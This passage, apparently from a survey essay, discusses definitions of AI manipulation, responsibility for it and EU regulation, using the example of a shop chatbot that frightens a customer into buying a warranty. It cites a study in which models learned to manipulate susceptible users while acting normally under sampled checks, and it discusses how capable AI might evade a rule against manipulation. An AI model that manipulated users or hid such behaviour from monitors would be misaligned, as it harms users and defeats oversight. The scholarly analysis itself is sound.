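They discuss four features that a definition of manipulation might include (incentive, intent, covertness and harm) and explain why each is hard to apply, but they do not offer a definition of their own. Without intent in the definition, a system would count as manipulative even if it told the exam story only once, while trying replies at random. They therefore suggest that a system has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective.

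They also report the conditions for intent that Hal Ashton adapted from criminal law. The system must have had alternatives, be able to observe the result, foresee that its act will cause the result, and benefit from it. The chatbot with two replies lacks foresight, because it has only learned which reply sells more. A language model that plans its reply in writing, and notes that Ana is worried about her exams, comes much closer. Changing tactics after one fails is also some evidence of planning, for example if Ana says that the story doesn't frighten her and the model switches to making her feel guilty.

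Carroll and colleagues think that manipulation probably has to be covert. On their view, someone who knows about an influence is persuaded if she accepts it and coerced if she does not. Their view therefore can't count open guilt trips as manipulation, and Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition has the same problem. To measure harm, we need to know how a person would have changed without the system, since people's beliefs change anyway. A system can also change beliefs without doing harm, as a program that sets maths exercises must do to be useful. Which changes are harmful is partly a political question.

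Later researchers have partly avoided these problems by measuring behaviour. Akbulut and colleagues, for instance, could count tactics and changes of mind without judging intent.

### Carelessness about reasons

In Klenk's view, a manipulator wants to influence someone effectively, but revealing reasons to her is not why he chooses his method. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this negligence. A persuader wants her to change her mind because she has seen a reason to. A coercer also needs her to see a reason, since a threat works by giving her one. A manipulator will use a reason if it works, but he would just as readily use anything else that worked.

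This does not require an honest influencer to be unselfish. Klenk gives the example of a marketer whose poster lists the real benefits of a new medicine. The marketer need not care about the goals of the people who walk past it.

In a case that Klenk takes from the designer Harry Brignull, a website owner uses software that tests several designs on visitors and automatically keeps the one that sells most. The winning design may trick people, even though the owner never meant it to. On Klenk's view, the owner has still acted manipulatively, because he did not care how the design worked. Klenk extends this view to the software itself by considering its function. If a video site's suggestions serve to keep people watching rather than to show them what is worth watching, we can call the suggestions manipulative without assuming that the site has a mind.

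Klenk suggests testing for indifference by comparing what a system says with what it would have said if it had aimed to reveal reasons. The shop's chatbot fails because its advice ignores the laptop's records. But an indifferent chatbot could pass this test if well-informed customers happen to buy more, so researchers should also check whether it mentions facts that would cost the shop a sale.

As Klenk admits, his view may imply that all generative AI is manipulative, since a program that predicts text does not aim to reveal reasons. A bare text predictor would not count as manipulative, because it does not aim to influence anyone either, but developers usually train chatbots further on people's approval. People approve of some answers because they give good reasons and of others because they sound authoritative, so this training selects for good reasons to some extent. This suggests that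 indifference to reasons comes in degrees, though *Interpersonal Manipulation* treats manipulation as a yes-or-no matter.

Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, considers the target instead. If Iago turned out to be a robot, there would be just as much wrong with Othello's jealousy. If Othello had become jealous because of a bad dream, his story would be tragic but nobody would say he had been manipulated. Klenk concludes that a person's behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it in the relevant sense. On this view, Ana can be a victim of manipulation even if the chatbot intends nothing, provided that she suffers an injustice through it. But the account depends heavily on what "the relevant sense" means, because an injustice can also explain behaviour that isn't manipulated. For example, if someone steals Ana's bicycle, the theft explains why she takes the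 bus.

### What a user can discount

A system that optimises Ana's response treats her as part of its environment. As in a decision problem, her purchases are outcomes whose probability depends on what the system says. It learns by trial and error which replies sell to people like her, so it does not have to work out what she thinks of the shop.

Ana can reason about the shop, as a player in a game does. If she knows that its chatbot learned from sales, she can ignore the recommendation as cheap talk. But suppose she asks a general-purpose assistant, and its operator may have a secret deal with a warranty company. As before, a quarter of laptops are fragile, and she should buy only if the chance that hers is fragile is at least 7/12. An honest assistant recommends the warranty only for fragile laptops, whereas one with a secret deal always recommends it. If a share *s* of assistants have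 such deals, the chance that her laptop is fragile after a recommendation is

¼ / (¼ + ¾*s*) = 1 / (1 + 3*s*)

This is at least 7/12 as long as *s* is no more than 5/21 (about 24%). Below that level, a perfectly rational Ana follows every recommendation, and operators with secret deals profit from the reputation of the honest ones. Above it, she ignores every recommendation, including those from honest operators' assistants. If operators had to reveal their deals, she could ignore only the assistants whose operators had one.

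Private conversations make this harder because only Ana sees what a chatbot tells her, whereas journalists, rivals and regulators can read a newspaper advertisement. Carroll and colleagues cite the legal scholar Lauren Willis's point that companies using personalised advertising may produce too many versions to monitor or even recover. Courts often ask how a reasonable person would respond to an advertisement, but that question makes little sense for an advertisement written for one person at one moment.

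Tailoring also removes the protection that attentive customers give to inattentive ones. In 2024 Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom rewarded manipulative replies. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with the rest. Someone who checked a sample of ordinary conversations could easily have missed the manipulation.

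The seller also has far more experience than the buyer. Suppose one wording sells to 10% of customers and another to 11%. A shop needs about 15,000 conversations with each wording to have a four-in-five chance of detecting this difference by the usual statistical standard. A chatbot that holds a million conversations a month has enough in about a day. Ana, who buys a laptop every few years, will never notice that the second wording moves people.

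### Can a rule against manipulation constrain an AI system?

With an exact definition of manipulation, designers might build a rule against it into an AI system. Steven Byrnes, in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, doubts that this will work. He studies how to make a future AI safe if its motivations resemble those of the human brain, and he wants a definition that would still constrain such a system when it understood people far better than we do.

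His difficulty is that people work out what they want partly by talking to others, so they have no fixed set of desires that a manipulator would change and a good adviser would leave alone. Game theory does not help much, because it usually takes the players' ultimate goals as given.

Byrnes thinks we ordinarily distinguish manipulation from counsel by tracing an act back to somebody's free will. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we say Bob's will was the real source of the act. But we picture free will as uncaused, and everyone's desires have causes. Byrnes expects a very capable AI to see people accurately, as systems that respond to circumstances, and to have little use for our distinction. He adds that people tend to call influence "counsel" when they like it and "manipulation" when they don't. An AI with some other strong goal might therefore change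 our standards gradually and classify each step as counsel.

Byrnes considers several replacements. As a stopgap, Max Harms has proposed penalising an AI for changing people's values from what they would have been if it had done nothing. Harms admits this would discourage the AI from discussing the history of philosophy. Another proposal is that an AI should give us relevant information without aiming at any particular effect on what we want. Byrnes finds this attractive but thinks nobody can explain a new and difficult idea without caring whether the listener understands it, and what people understand affects what they want.

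The best reply starts with cases that do not depend on uncaused free will. One reader replied to Byrnes that we can describe deception as giving someone false beliefs that predictably lead her to serve your ends. The seller who made up a story about a bad batch of laptops did this to Ana, whatever the truth about free will. Noggle's and Klenk's accounts do not rely on uncaused free will either. A rule could cover such cases even if it left others undecided, as many useful laws do.

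Wanting someone to understand a choice is also different from wanting her to choose a particular option. A developer could give the chatbot the same reward whether or not Ana buys the warranty, provided she can afterwards state the failure rate and the case for and against buying. The chatbot could then persist in explaining without pushing her towards a purchase.

However, the developer can do this only because somebody can check the failure rate. Byrnes is most concerned with an AI that explains discoveries nobody else has made, where no examiner would know the right answers. Users could ask such a system to report anything they would consider manipulative, but if it had other goals, it might look for ways to influence them that they would not recognise. The reply therefore supports rules for shop chatbots and similar products but does not remove Byrnes's doubt about much more capable systems.

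### Who is responsible

Carroll and colleagues insist that talk of a system's intent does not excuse its designers. Someone who intentionally uses an AI system to manipulate people has even less excuse. In one of Klenk's examples, a fraudster uses a system to write a message that seems to come from a child in distress, then sends it to the child's parent. An AI system fits the legal role of innocent agent at least as well as the deceived nurse does, because it is not a responsible adult. The developer may share the blame if it could easily have prevented such messages.

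In the shop example, nobody wanted the chatbot to tell the exam story, so the developer's blame depends on how likely it should have thought such tactics were and how hard they would have been to prevent. Kenton and colleagues warned in 2021 that training on human feedback could reward manipulation, so a developer can hardly claim it couldn't have foreseen this. It could also have easily checked, before release, whether the chatbot gave different advice about sturdy and fragile laptops.

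The shop deployed the chatbot, asked for more sales and keeps the money. If its managers read the conversations, notice the exam story and leave it in place, they have adopted the tactic as their own. If they avoid reading the conversations, they resemble the doctor who was too lazy to read the warnings on a medicine. The developer may know how the training worked but not what customers hear, while the shop may know the reverse. Each could then plead ignorance of what the other knows, unless their contract requires them to share it.

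If both took every reasonable precaution and the chatbot still misled Ana, perhaps nobody is to blame. Renzo's principle would not require the shop to pay, because it applies only to culpable or reckless interference. But Ana still has a good case for a refund, as in cases of undue influence, because whether the shop may keep the money does not depend on anyone's intent.

Ana bears little responsibility, since she could not allow for an aim that nobody had disclosed. But a nurse who knows that a drug company supplies the assistant she consults should check its advice before giving a patient that company's drug.

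### The European ban and a proposed right

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, prohibits selling or using an AI system that deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques under two conditions. The techniques must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They must also lead someone to a decision that she would not otherwise have made and that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

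In the EU AI Act's ban on manipulation, the word "purposefully" suggests that somebody must have intended the manipulation, whereas "effect" suggests that intent isn't required. The Act's preamble says that the company need not have intended the harm. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 go further and say that the ban can cover manipulative techniques that a system learned in training without anyone intending it. They leave lawful persuasion outside the ban.

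The requirement of significant harm excludes much of what happens to Ana. Overpaying 40 for a warranty is probably not significant harm, but the rule might well cover a companion chatbot that pressed a depressed user to cut off her family. Other EU rules protect consumers from misleading sales practices that do less harm.

Most American laws against deceptive trade practices do not require intent, but Carroll and colleagues cite Willis as saying that courts still treat it as a key piece of evidence. A customer who dealt only with a trained model may have no evidence of intent to offer.

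Sunstein has argued since 2021 for a right not to be manipulated. He thinks the moral right should appeal to Kantians, because manipulation fails to respect people's autonomy, and to those who care about welfare, because people usually know more about their own lives than the outsiders who steer them. He is more cautious about a general legal right, because "manipulation" is vague and a law against all of it would cover too much. He would start by banning particular practices in which manipulation amounts to theft.

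Subscriptions that take one click to start and an hour to cancel would suit a rule that doesn't depend on what the company or its software intended, because an inspector can time the cancellation. Such a rule would be harder to write against the exam story, because the same story might be a fair warning to a student with a fragile laptop.
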